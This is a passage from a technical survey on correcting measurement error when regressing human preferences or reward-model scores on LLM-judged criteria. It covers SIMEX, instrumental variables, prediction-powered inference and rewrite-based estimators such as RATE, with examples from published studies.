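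SIMEX is still attractive for models with no simple formula, because it only requires refitting the model. *Does Timing Matter?* calls it model-agnostic but warns that it can be no better than the estimate of the error variance. It also has two limitations that matter for interpretable heads. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), there has been very little work on SIMEX with errors in several variables at once. *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) shows that SIMEX fails with the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, unless a step for choosing variables is added. Heads with an L1 penalty would have the same problem.

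### An application to judge-scored criteria

In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) applied SIMEX to criteria scored by a language model. They studied research interviews, but their regression resembles an interpretable head. GPT-5.4 scored 16,940 interview responses from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, and from 1 to 5 on how much each response seemed to have contributed to the published study's findings. A linear regression then predicted the contribution score from the seven criteria and three computed features such as length, allowing for differences between participants and between projects.

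Clarity got a weight of almost zero, although designers of automated interviewers often use it as a measure of quality. Ivey and colleagues asked whether errors in the clarity scores could be the reason. They ran SIMEX with noise based on Krippendorff's alpha, which they had measured on 100 excerpts that people also scored. These are the raw weights:

| Criterion | Alpha, GPT-5.4 and humans | Original weight | Weight after SIMEX | p-value after SIMEX |
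|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a research question | 0.690 | 0.922 | 1.320 | <0.001 |
| Personal meaning to the participant | 0.868 | 0.210 | 0.210 | <0.001 |
| Specificity | 0.789 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.764 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| Spontaneity | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.002 | 0.958 |
| Understandable out of context | 0.679 | 0.030 | −0.013 | 0.548 |
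| Clarity | 0.606 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.719 |

All the weights except that of clarity were statistically significant in the original regression, and three of them lost significance after the correction. Spontaneity (offering more than the question asked for) lost nearly all its weight, probably because it had been picking up weight from relevance to the research question, whose weight rose by 43%. The weight of the interviewer's question halved, but its standard error grew from 0.013 to about 0.022, so a modest real effect is still possible.

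The weight on clarity stayed small. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.07, and even the upper end is a third of the weight on personal meaning. Ivey and colleagues also rescored everything with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with two rewritten prompts for GPT-5.4. The standardised weight on clarity never exceeded 0.02, while the weight on relevance to a research question was always about 0.5.

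This is fairly good evidence, but GPT-5.4 scored both the criteria and the outcome, so its errors on the two may be related, and SIMEX assumes they aren't. If GPT-5.4 scored relevant-sounding responses too high on both scales, the correction would have enlarged an effect that was already too big.

The alphas are also probably too high for the full dataset. Ivey and colleagues chose the 100 excerpts so that every rating was about equally common, which spreads the scores out. Judging by the ratio of standardised to raw weights, clarity varied less in the full dataset than any other judged criterion, and its standard deviation was about half that of personal meaning. The reliability of clarity in the full dataset may therefore be well below 0.6, in which case SIMEX added too little noise and corrected too little.

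### Limits without a reliability estimate

A regression on ratings puts limits on the underlying weight even if nobody has measured the reliability. The economist Ragnar Frisch worked these out in the 1930s. For a single criterion, regressing the rating on the score gives a weight that is too small. Regressing the score on the rating and taking the reciprocal of the slope gives a weight that is too large, because this treats all the scatter as error in the score. If the error is classical, the underlying weight lies between the two. The upper limit is the weight from the first regression divided by the squared correlation.

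The published HelpSteer2 statistics are enough to calculate these limits for each criterion on its own, in points of helpfulness per point of the criterion:

| Criterion | Lower limit | Upper limit | Corrected with the reliabilities above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.97 | 3.9 | 1.41 |
| Complexity | 0.33 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.10 | 28 | 0.13 |

An upper limit of 28 points on a scale from 0 to 4 is no limit at all. The method works well for a criterion that already predicts the rating closely and is useless for the criteria with small weights, which are the ones in question. Even a rough reliability estimate is far more informative. (The slopes for coherence and correctness are similar because a full point of coherence is an unusually large difference in these data.)

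In 1984, Steven Klepper and Edward Leamer extended the limits to several noisy criteria. The researcher runs one regression with the rating as the outcome and another for each criterion, with that criterion as the outcome, then solves each equation for the rating to get a set of weights. If every set has the same pattern of signs, the underlying weights lie within the region that the sets enclose. If the signs differ, the data alone put no limit on the weights.

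The signs can easily differ. If the errors in the halo example are unrelated and everything else that affects the rating has a variance of 1, the ordinary regression gives weights of 0.52 on correctness and 0.35 on coherence. Reversing it on correctness gives 2.28 and −0.18, and reversing it on coherence gives −0.27 and 2.98. Someone with only these data couldn't tell which quality people like. Klepper and Leamer therefore also worked out how outside information, such as a ceiling on the noise, restores the limits.

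### The break-even reliability

Another approach is to ask how unreliable a score would have to be to hide an effect worth caring about. Let $w$ be the fitted weight on raw scores and $\beta_0$ the smallest underlying weight that would count as important. For a criterion that is uncorrelated with the others, the break-even reliability is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{w}{\beta_0}.$$

If the real reliability is above this, random error alone can't have reduced a weight of $\beta_0$ to $w$. Using the upper end of the confidence interval for $w$ also allows for chance. In the interview study, the upper end for clarity was 0.036 before correction. Personal meaning had a weight of 0.21, so clarity could matter as much only if the reliability of its scores were 0.17 or less. That is far below 0.6, but may be possible for scores that vary so little.

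In preference data, the break-even figure refers to score *differences*, and it can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose coherence has a fitted weight of 0.05 and an underlying weight of 0.5 would be important. The break-even reliability is 0.1, which sounds like a hopeless scorer. But if the two scores in a pair have a correlation $r$ of 0.4, the matching reliability for single scores is

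$$\lambda = r + \lambda^*(1 - r) = 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.46,$$

and plenty of real scorers do no better than that on subjective criteria.

The same reasoning applies to repetition, which had weights of only 0.014 and 0.015 in Go and colleagues' two models and seemed the best candidate for a quality that people don't mind. The scores were standardised, so the earlier factor $\lambda_d/\sqrt{\lambda}$ applies. An underlying weight of 0.2 would shrink to 0.015 if the repetition scores had a reliability of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.4 within pairs. If the correlation were only 0.1, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.12 for the same shrinkage. Go and colleagues report neither number, but scoring a few hundred of the pairs a second time would give an estimate of both.

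## Correcting weights with a second measurement

The corrections above use a reliability figure, and a small error in that figure can change the sign of a weight. A researcher who has every response scored a second time can estimate the underlying weight from the two sets of scores without that figure.

### One score as an instrument for the other

Suppose two judges score the coherence of each response. As before, the rating is $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is true coherence, and the two scores are

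$$s_1 = x + u_1, \qquad s_2 = x + u_2.$$

An ordinary regression on the first score divides its covariance with the rating by its variance, and the weight shrinks because that variance includes noise. If the two judges' errors are unrelated to each other, to $x$ and to $\varepsilon$, the covariance of the two scores contains no noise:

$$\text{Cov}(s_2, s_1) = \text{Var}(x), \qquad \text{Cov}(s_2, y) = \beta\,\text{Var}(x).$$

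Dividing the second covariance by the first gives

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(s_2, y)}{\text{Cov}(s_2, s_1)}.$$

Statisticians call $s_2$ an instrument for $s_1$. Responses that the first judge scores highly include many that this judge happened to overrate. But the first judge is as likely to underrate as to overrate the responses that the *second* judge scores highly, so the first judge's average score for that group is about right. The comparison between this average and the group's average rating is therefore about right too.

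In the earlier example with four responses, the true coherence and the ratings are both 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the first judge's scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 give a slope of 0.5. If a second judge's scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, multiplying them by the ratings gives 2, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1. Multiplying the two judges' scores together gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which also average 1. Dividing the first average by the second gives 1, the underlying weight.

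If the judges are equally good, this is the same as dividing the fitted weight by the correlation between their scores. The correction also works when the second judge is much worse than the first. If $s_2 = a + bx + u_2$, $b$ appears in both covariances and cancels. A judge that reverses the scale on a random quarter of the responses is still a valid instrument, since the reversals only halve $b$. The first judge's scale matters because it sets the units of the weight.

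For preference pairs, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two judges' score *differences*.

### Several criteria

With several criteria, write $C$ for the table of covariances between each of the second judge's scores and each of the first judge's, and $c$ for the covariances between the second judge's scores and the rating. The estimated weights are

$$\hat\beta = C^{-1} c.$$

A criterion that a program counts exactly, such as length, goes into both sets of scores and acts as its own instrument. In the earlier example of a noisy correctness score and an exact length, $C$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and $c$ is (1, 0.6). This gives the true weights, 1 for correctness and 0 for length, without assuming a reliability.

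This method also removes halo effects that differ from judge to judge, because the table $C$ contains only covariances *between* judges. With such a halo, the estimates in the earlier halo example equal the underlying weights of 1.0 and 0.4, whereas subtracting only the error variances overcorrected badly. A halo that both judges share, for example because the same confident opening impresses them both, remains in $C$.

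Correlation between criteria makes the corrected weights much less precise. Suppose two criteria with small weights and reliabilities of 0.5 are each scored twice on 1,000 rated responses. The true criteria each have a variance of 1, and so does the combined effect of everything else on the rating. If the true criteria are uncorrelated, the standard error of each weight is about 0.045. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.12.

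### Using each score as an instrument for the other

Either judge's score can be the instrument, and the two choices usually give somewhat different estimates. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) proposes using both, in a method called obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV). ORIV stacks two copies of the data. In one copy the second score is the instrument for the first, and in the other the roles are reversed. The result is an average of the two estimates. Because every response appears twice, the standard errors have to be clustered by response.

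With an underlying weight of 1, a reliability of 0.5 and 1,000 rated responses, the standard error is about 0.063 with one instrument and 0.055 with ORIV. Ordinary regression has a smaller standard error, 0.027, but its estimates center on 0.5, half the underlying weight.

For a very small weight, this loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of the correction. If the underlying weight is 0.05, the typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 0.034 for the uncorrected estimate and 0.039 for ORIV. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, likewise argue that ignoring measurement error in a linear regression is sometimes acceptable. That advice suits someone who wants the smallest average error, but judging whether a criterion could matter requires an interval centred on the right value.

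Healy's (2026) lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, cover Gillen and colleagues' results. One simulation has two identical quantities, each measured twice with as much noise as signal, in samples of 100. The mean raw correlation is 0.50. Averaging the two measurements of each quantity raises it only to 0.66, and ORIV gives 1.00.

An example from their surveys of Caltech students resembles the problem of length and quality. In a sample of 783, men chose to enter a competition 19 percentage points more often than women. One set of controls for risk attitudes and overconfidence reduced the gap to 11 points, which was still statistically significant. Including all 76 available controls reduced it to 5 points. When Gillen and colleagues instead instrumented the controls with duplicate measurements, the gap was 0.6 points. The first set of controls were too noisy to fully remove the effect of risk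 attitudes and confidence.

They also advise experimenters to keep the errors independent by asking the second question with different numbers and response options, in another part of the study. For language-model judges, the nearest equivalents are a reworded prompt, a separate call and a different model.

### Do language-model judges meet the conditions?

A second score has to satisfy three conditions. It must be related to the true criterion, its error must be unrelated to the error in the first score, and it may be connected to the preference only through the criteria in the regression. *A Comparison of Three Methods of Mendelian Randomization*, which concerns genetic instruments in medicine, points out that the data can't confirm that an instrument meets the third condition. Researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the subject.

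Relevance is easy to check, and large preference datasets usually have enough of it. By a common rule of thumb, the F statistic from regressing the first score on the second should be above 10. If two judges' score differences correlate at only 0.2, the F statistic is about 417 with 10,000 pairs but about 8 with 200. The requirement is stricter with several criteria, because the second coherence score has to predict variation in the first that the other criteria don't.

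The weakest assumption in this correction is that the two measurements have independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better response in preference pairs with trusted labels, and correlated their mistakes. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The errors were as correlated between prompt styles as within them, so rewording the prompt may do little to make a second score independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right in 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing frontier models from different companies didn't help, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Combining a frontier model with a small open-weight one gave the lowest correlation, 0.07.

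*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. All nine were wrong on about 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole set.

These are errors in overall verdicts, and errors in criterion scores could be more or less correlated. For criterion scores on a sample from HelpSteer2, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports an average agreement (weighted kappa) of 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. If the judges measured the same thing as the human labelers and made independent errors, the human labels would need a reliability of about 0.15 to produce both figures, far below that of any criterion in HelpSteer2. Part of the gap could come from judges being stricter than people, which lowers kappa but doesn't affect weights. The rest of the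 gap suggests that the judges share errors.

The last condition fails when the second judge's error is related to the preference. If annotators like a confident tone and the second judge mistakes it for coherence, the instrument picks up the effect of tone. The correction can then move the weight further from its underlying value. In the earlier example of an error shared between a score and a preference, the underlying weight was 0.2 and the fitted weight was 0.3. If a second judge has the same bias, and the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.46.

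### What shared errors do to the estimate

When the judges' errors are related to each other but not to the preference, the damage is milder. If both scores of a single criterion have reliability $\lambda$ and their errors have correlation $q$, the estimate tends to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + q(1-\lambda)}\,\beta.$$

This table gives the estimate for an underlying weight of 1, using some of the error correlations that Hossain and colleagues found:

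| Error correlation | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 1 (the same as no correction) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Positively correlated errors leave the correction incomplete, but they don't make the estimate worse than the uncorrected weight. An incomplete correction may still put two criteria in the right order. In the earlier example, noise put the fitted weights in the wrong order, with 0.30 for criterion A and 0.36 for criterion B. With a second judge and an error correlation of 0.56, the estimates are 0.43 for A and 0.38 for B.

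A shared halo distorts the estimates more. In the example with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for coherence, suppose the judges' errors on the same criterion have a correlation of 0.56, and the shared part of those errors is mostly halo, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two criteria. The estimated weights are then 0.68 and 0.16, so coherence appears to count for 23% as much as correctness instead of 40%.

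A third judge makes it possible to look for shared errors. If three judges, 1, 2 and 3, measure the same thing with independent errors, the reliability of judge 1 is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}},$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between two judges' scores. An implausible answer means that at least one assumption is wrong.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) uses two language models' scores as instruments for each other and reports the figures needed for this check. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 descriptions of work tasks for how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rescored a fifth of them. In a regression on wages, ORIV raised the score's weight from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya takes this as direct evidence of classical error, but the calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent.

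GPT-4o-mini also scored 114 of the tasks. The correlations were 0.77 between Haiku and Sonnet, 0.41 between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.31 between Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. The formula gives Haiku an impossible reliability of 1.02. With only 114 tasks, chance could account for the excess over 1, but Haiku would then be almost perfectly reliable and ORIV would have nothing to correct. More likely, the two Claude models share errors. Espinal Maya recommends choosing instruments from the same model family because their scores agree more closely. That seems backwards, since shared errors also raise agreement.

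### Choices instead of ratings

Software usually computes these estimates with two-stage least squares. The first stage regresses the first score on the second score. The second stage regresses the outcome on the first stage's predictions. For ratings, this gives exactly the ratio of covariances above.

The method can be adapted to choices by using a logistic regression in the second stage, but econometricians call this a "forbidden regression". *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* gives the objection that a non-linear model doesn't guarantee residuals that are uncorrelated with the instrument. The weights shrink because the first stage fails to predict part of true coherence, as in the earlier formula for choices.

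With normally distributed scores, the first stage's prediction is the best estimate of true coherence from the second score, so the remaining shrinkage is the same as after regression calibration. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports almost no bias from regression calibration in logistic simulations with reliabilities of 0.2 or more. The forbidden regression therefore causes little bias when the weights are small.

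The simplest way to avoid it is to code each choice as 1 or 0 and use the linear method anyway. A logistic weight of 0.5 then becomes a linear weight of about 0.12, or 12 percentage points per unit. If the true score differences are normally distributed, the covariance of every criterion with the choice shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between the linear weights equal the ratios between the underlying ones. These ratios are enough to support claims about relative importance. *Frameworks for Estimating Causal Effects in Observational Settings* (2022) cites simulations in which linear models of this kind came close to the correct effect, while a popular alternative, adding the first-stage residuals to the second stage, did much worse.

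Buzas and Stefanski, in *Instrumental Variable Estimation in Generalized Linear Measurement Error Models*, derived estimating equations that remain unbiased for a family of models that includes logistic regression. Hardin and Carroll (2003), in *Variance estimation for the instrumental variables approach to measurement error*, give standard errors for this family. Yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response contains a refusal, have a close parallel in medicine. *Matched case-control data with a misclassified exposure* develops instruments for studies that match patients with healthy people. When each patient has one match, the likelihood has the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the patient in place of the chosen response.

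The simple two-stage method is enough if the goal is only to test whether a weight is zero. *Bias due to participant overlap in two‐sample Mendelian randomization* notes that when the outcome is binary, the method's estimate is approximate but its test for no effect is still valid.

### Repeated measurements from separate samples

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, August 2026) proposes a way to get an instrument without scoring any text twice. The researcher randomly splits the texts into two halves and matches each text in the first half with the most similar text in the second, usually by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). A model scores both texts, and the match's score becomes the instrument for the original text's score. The two scores should correlate because the texts are alike, while chance errors in scoring different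 texts should be unrelated.

Canen and Enamorado tested this on simulated documents with a true weight of −2, repeating each scenario 500 times. With 20,000 documents and medium noise, the typical error was 0.68 for ordinary regression and 0.17 for the split-sample method. With 5,000 documents and little noise, ordinary regression did better (0.18 against 0.25) because there was little bias to remove and the matches were less precise. When all the scores shared a distortion, the split-sample method hardly helped, with a typical error of 0.92 at medium noise compared with 1.01 for ordinary regression.

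They also reanalysed two studies in political science. One, based on more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, had found that speeches on topics associated with women got weaker reactions. The correction strengthened the weight for applause from −0.100 to −0.138 and the one for interjections from −0.162 to −0.216, but barely changed the weight for getting any reaction at all. The other study had found that Chinese firms facing more political risk spent more on fighting poverty after a government campaign began in 2015. The correction raised the weight for this relationship from 0.016 to 0.021 and its standard error from 0.003 to 0.007.

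The method estimates the weight on the model's average score for a text, so it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time. Preference data creates another problem because similar responses tend to have a similar length, topic and level of accuracy, and annotators react to all of these. Unless the regression includes these qualities, they link the similar response's coherence score to the preference. Canen and Enamorado's result for imperfect matches rules this out by assuming that the unexplained part of the outcome is unrelated to the text. For a prompted judge, scoring the *same* response again with random sampling on gives a better match, and the chance errors are just as independent.

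*Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) takes its instruments from a single random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The predictions of some trees can serve as instruments for those of another if the trees' errors are uncorrelated. A developer could build criterion scorers this way, but trees trained on the same human ratings will share any bias in those ratings.

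### Checking a random subset by hand

The errors do not need to be independent if people score a random subset of the responses. This matters because, as Camuffo and colleagues point out, a language model that is right 95% of the time can still cause arbitrary bias when its errors are related to other variables in the analysis. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL), both introduced in 2023, use the human scores to measure and remove that bias.

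The basic step is easiest to follow when the model's score is the outcome. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write it as

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the model's score for text $i$, $Y_i$ is the human score, $\pi_i$ is the probability that a person checks the text, and $S_i$ is 1 if someone did and 0 otherwise. Suppose people check 500 of 10,000 responses, so $\pi_i$ is 0.05. An unchecked response with a model score of 4 keeps its 4. A checked response with a model score of 4 and a human score of 3 becomes 4 − 20 = −16. That is absurd as a score, but each checked response stands in for 20, and the average over the whole set equals the human average apart from chance. PPI uses the model's score directly as $g$. DSL first trains a small model on the checked texts to predict the human score from the language model's output and other variables.

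In an interpretable head, the criterion scores are inputs, and using values like −16 as inputs would add enormous noise, so the correction has to be applied to the averages that the regression uses. Suppose the model's scores have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1.4 with the rating, which gives a weight of 0.7. In the checked subset, the human scores have a variance lower by 1 and a covariance lower by 0.4. Subtracting these differences gives a weight of 1.0/1.0 = 1. This corrects for both random error and error related to the rating, and an instrument would have failed to correct for the second. The same approach works for a Bradley–Terry head, where the researcher corrects the sums that maximum likelihood sets to zero, which avoids a forbidden regression. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) comes with tutorials that apply software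 for both methods to error in an input.

The human checks also limit precision, and Wang and Li studied how to get more precision from them in November 2026. A language model can return a probability for each category instead of only the most likely one. Wang and Li compared the two forms of output in three collections of text (news sentences, online comments and reports of protests), with three language models and 2,000 random draws of human labels for each comparison. Using the probabilities reduced the typical error of the regression weights in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21% with PPI and by 0.6% to 4% with DSL. Without any human correction, it reduced the error in only five of the nine.

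The improvement for DSL was equivalent to up to about 12% of the human labels when few were available. The labels in these experiments were outcomes, so the size of the gain for criterion scores used as inputs is unknown. Some gain is likely, since a probability of 0.55 for a 3 and 0.45 for a 4 contains more information than a score of 3 alone.

### When the human scores are noisy

PPI and DSL estimate the weight that the researcher would get if people had scored every response. If those human scores contain random error, that weight is too small. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) makes this point with 10,489 nationally aired television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations of them. Two people often disagree about whether an ad is "narrative". The weight these methods estimate equals the underlying weight multiplied by the reliability of the human rating, and having people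 check more ads doesn't remove the difference.

Suppose coherence has an underlying weight of 0.6, a single human rating has a reliability of 0.5, and a language model's score has a reliability of 0.7. With classical errors, the uncorrected weight of the model's score is 0.42. A perfect PPI correction changes it to 0.30, which is further from 0.6. The ad study found cases like this, mainly for features on which people disagreed most. In those cases, the uncorrected weights of the language model's labels were closer to a reliability-adjusted estimate than the weights of the human labels were. According to the study, standard validation metrics rarely reveal this problem because they treat the human labels as the truth.

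Its remedy is an instrumental-variable estimator that uses ratings from a second, independent person on ads whose outcomes are known. The simplest such estimator is the ratio from the start of this section, with two people in place of two judges. It requires the usual independence and exclusion assumptions. These are more plausible for two people working separately than for two similar language models, though people can also misjudge an ad in the same way.

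Correcting a weight takes more ratings when the raters are less reliable. Suppose the underlying weight is 0.5, the desired standard error is 0.05, and everything else that affects the outcome has a variance of 1. The simple ratio then needs about 530 twice-rated responses at a reliability of 0.8, 1,000 at 0.5 and 2,100 at 0.3.

### What researchers have tried on reward models

None of these studies corrected the weights of a reward model. Gillen and colleagues worked with economic experiments, Espinal Maya with wages, Canen and Enamorado with political texts, and the ad study with marketing data. Hossain and colleagues used preference pairs to measure shared errors. The closest work is the Bridge model of Maia Polo and colleagues, which adjusts a judge's verdicts to match human ones more closely but doesn't estimate how much people value each criterion.

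The data for a first attempt may already exist. Go and colleagues scored the same preference pairs with GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, a larger and a smaller model from different companies, so each model's scores could serve as instruments for the other's. Sharma and colleagues had labels from both GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Repetition would be a good test case, since its weight was about 0.015 with both of Go and colleagues' scorers. If we ignore overlap with other criteria, the corrected weight is roughly 0.015 divided by the correlation between the two models' score differences. If that correlation is 0.5, the corrected weight is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 20,000 pairs, and people in this dataset minded repetition very little. If it is 0.05, the corrected weight is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.26, and the scores are too poor to show how much people minded it.

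## Changing the criterion and watching the preference

The corrections so far start from responses that already differ, so they depend on scores of those differences. In an experiment, the researcher creates the difference. To test whether coherence matters, they could shuffle the sentences of the answer about the blue sky and see whether annotators like it less. If annotators do, and nothing else changed, the loss of coherence caused the drop, even if a scorer would have missed the shuffling.

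### Testing a model and testing people

The researcher can show the two versions to a reward model or to people, and the results may differ. In the earlier example, where correctness was measured with noise and length was measured exactly, annotators cared only about correctness, but the fitted weights were 0.39 for correctness and 0.37 for length. Lengthening a response by one standard deviation without changing its correctness would raise this model's reward by 0.37 and leave the annotators indifferent. Both results would be right, because the model rewards length even though the annotators don't value it.

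Making a response one standard deviation more correct would raise the reward by only 0.39 on average, although the annotators' underlying weight is 1. The head's weights are attenuated, and an experiment on the reward model can't undo that. It takes an experiment on people to find out whether they care more about a criterion than its weight in the head suggests.

Even that experiment measures the causal effect of the change, including any gain in perceived correctness, rather than the underlying weight. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal altered answer in the same way, as one where a single attribute changes, the features it affects change with it, and everything else stays constant. Nobody can produce such texts exactly, so researchers approximate them with language model rewrites.

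### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, a way to measure what a reward model rewards despite imperfect rewrites. The researchers told GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else, but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with that of these corrections.

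For a short answer and the attribute of length, RATE works like this:

1. The language model rewrites the answer to make it longer.
2. It then rewrites the long version to make it shorter again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the short version's reward from the long version's.

Long answers go through the same steps in the opposite direction. The estimate is the average over all answers and never uses the original's reward.

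One test used an attribute that shouldn't affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. A review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great", had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

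### Why the side effects cancel

Let $w$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not. Let $z$ stand for properties that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for those it may alter by accident, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and the reward must be a sum

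$$R = f(w, z) + g(\xi).$$

If $G$ is the average of $g(\xi)$ after a rewrite, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

$$[f(1,z) + G] - [f(0,z) + G] = f(1,z) - f(0,z),$$

which is the effect of the attribute. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same accidental change every time, as long as each change is equally likely in both directions.

The sum also can't represent interactions between criteria. If bullet points raise the reward of long answers but not of short ones, a rewriter that often uses bullet points will lead us to overestimate the value of length.

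Reber and colleagues say the method provably works under these conditions, but some of their printed examples probably violate the first one. In one example, GPT-4o made a response negative by changing a list of what a criminal justice degree is able to do into one of what it is *unable* to do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. The negative version was presumably also false. Because the falsehood appears only in that version, it doesn't cancel, and the estimated effect of sentiment includes a penalty for being wrong.

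### How well RATE worked

In the vowel test, Reber and colleagues took reviews that start with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. As the share grew, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

They then treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, because its score should hardly depend on length. Using about 9,000 film reviews, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. In the raw comparison, more and more of sentiment's effect appeared as an effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while RATE's again stayed near zero. In a third test, on 5,148 HelpSteer responses scored by ArmoRM, they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown but should have stayed the same. The raw estimate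 grew, while both rewrite-based estimates remained roughly constant.

On real reward models, raw averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. Their examples include four short answers from a question-and-answer dataset, scored by ArmoRM. Lengthening these answers raised the reward by 0.029 on average, but shortening them again lowered it by only 0.004, so most of the gain came from something that remained after the shortening, such as tidier writing or added facts. Four answers are a very small sample, and ArmoRM's adjustment for verbosity may have kept its length effect small.

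Newer reward models may have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, with incorrect ones averaging 184. They also had a language model lengthen the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model preferred the correct answers more often when they were lengthened, while several recent models preferred them less often and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Fein and colleagues also put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, which lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Adding a fixed phrase changes little else in the text, since no language model has to rewrite it.

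Researchers can only test properties they have thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose candidate properties, and found that one leading reward model often favours redundant spacing and invented content. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain why one response got a higher reward than another. It tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, the best explainer's proposals changed the reward as predicted 65% of the time when added and 59% when removed, and 48% passed both tests. Requiring both is a sensible precaution, because a single rewrite can also change the reward by tidying the text.

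### The same changes shown to people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to alter responses, making pairs that differed in length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Most of the judges were paid online workers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves. They compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences.

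People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. They chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. People and models both preferred the more structured version in about 90% of pairs. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

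In the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, the one with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time, so a regression on those data could easily give jargon a small positive weight. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an answer, people usually liked the answer less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because jargon in the training data may appear mostly in answers to technical questions, where it belongs, whereas the experiment added it to answers to general questions.

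The length result also contrasts with the positive weight on length in Arena votes. Although these questions came from Arena too, people preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. This supports the suspicion that natural long answers win partly because they contain more. However, GPT-4o's answers may already have been long enough, and with 89 usable pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 44%.

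The pairs may not have isolated length either. In one illustration, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels associated with stress", so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. If shortening removes these additions, rewriting twice doesn't cancel them.

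### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the reward models' preference for these properties. They took training pairs in which neither response had the property and rewrote the rejected response to add it. They then trained the models further on the new pairs, with the other response still marked as better. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

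| Property | How often the models prefer the version with more of it | How often the models disagree with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
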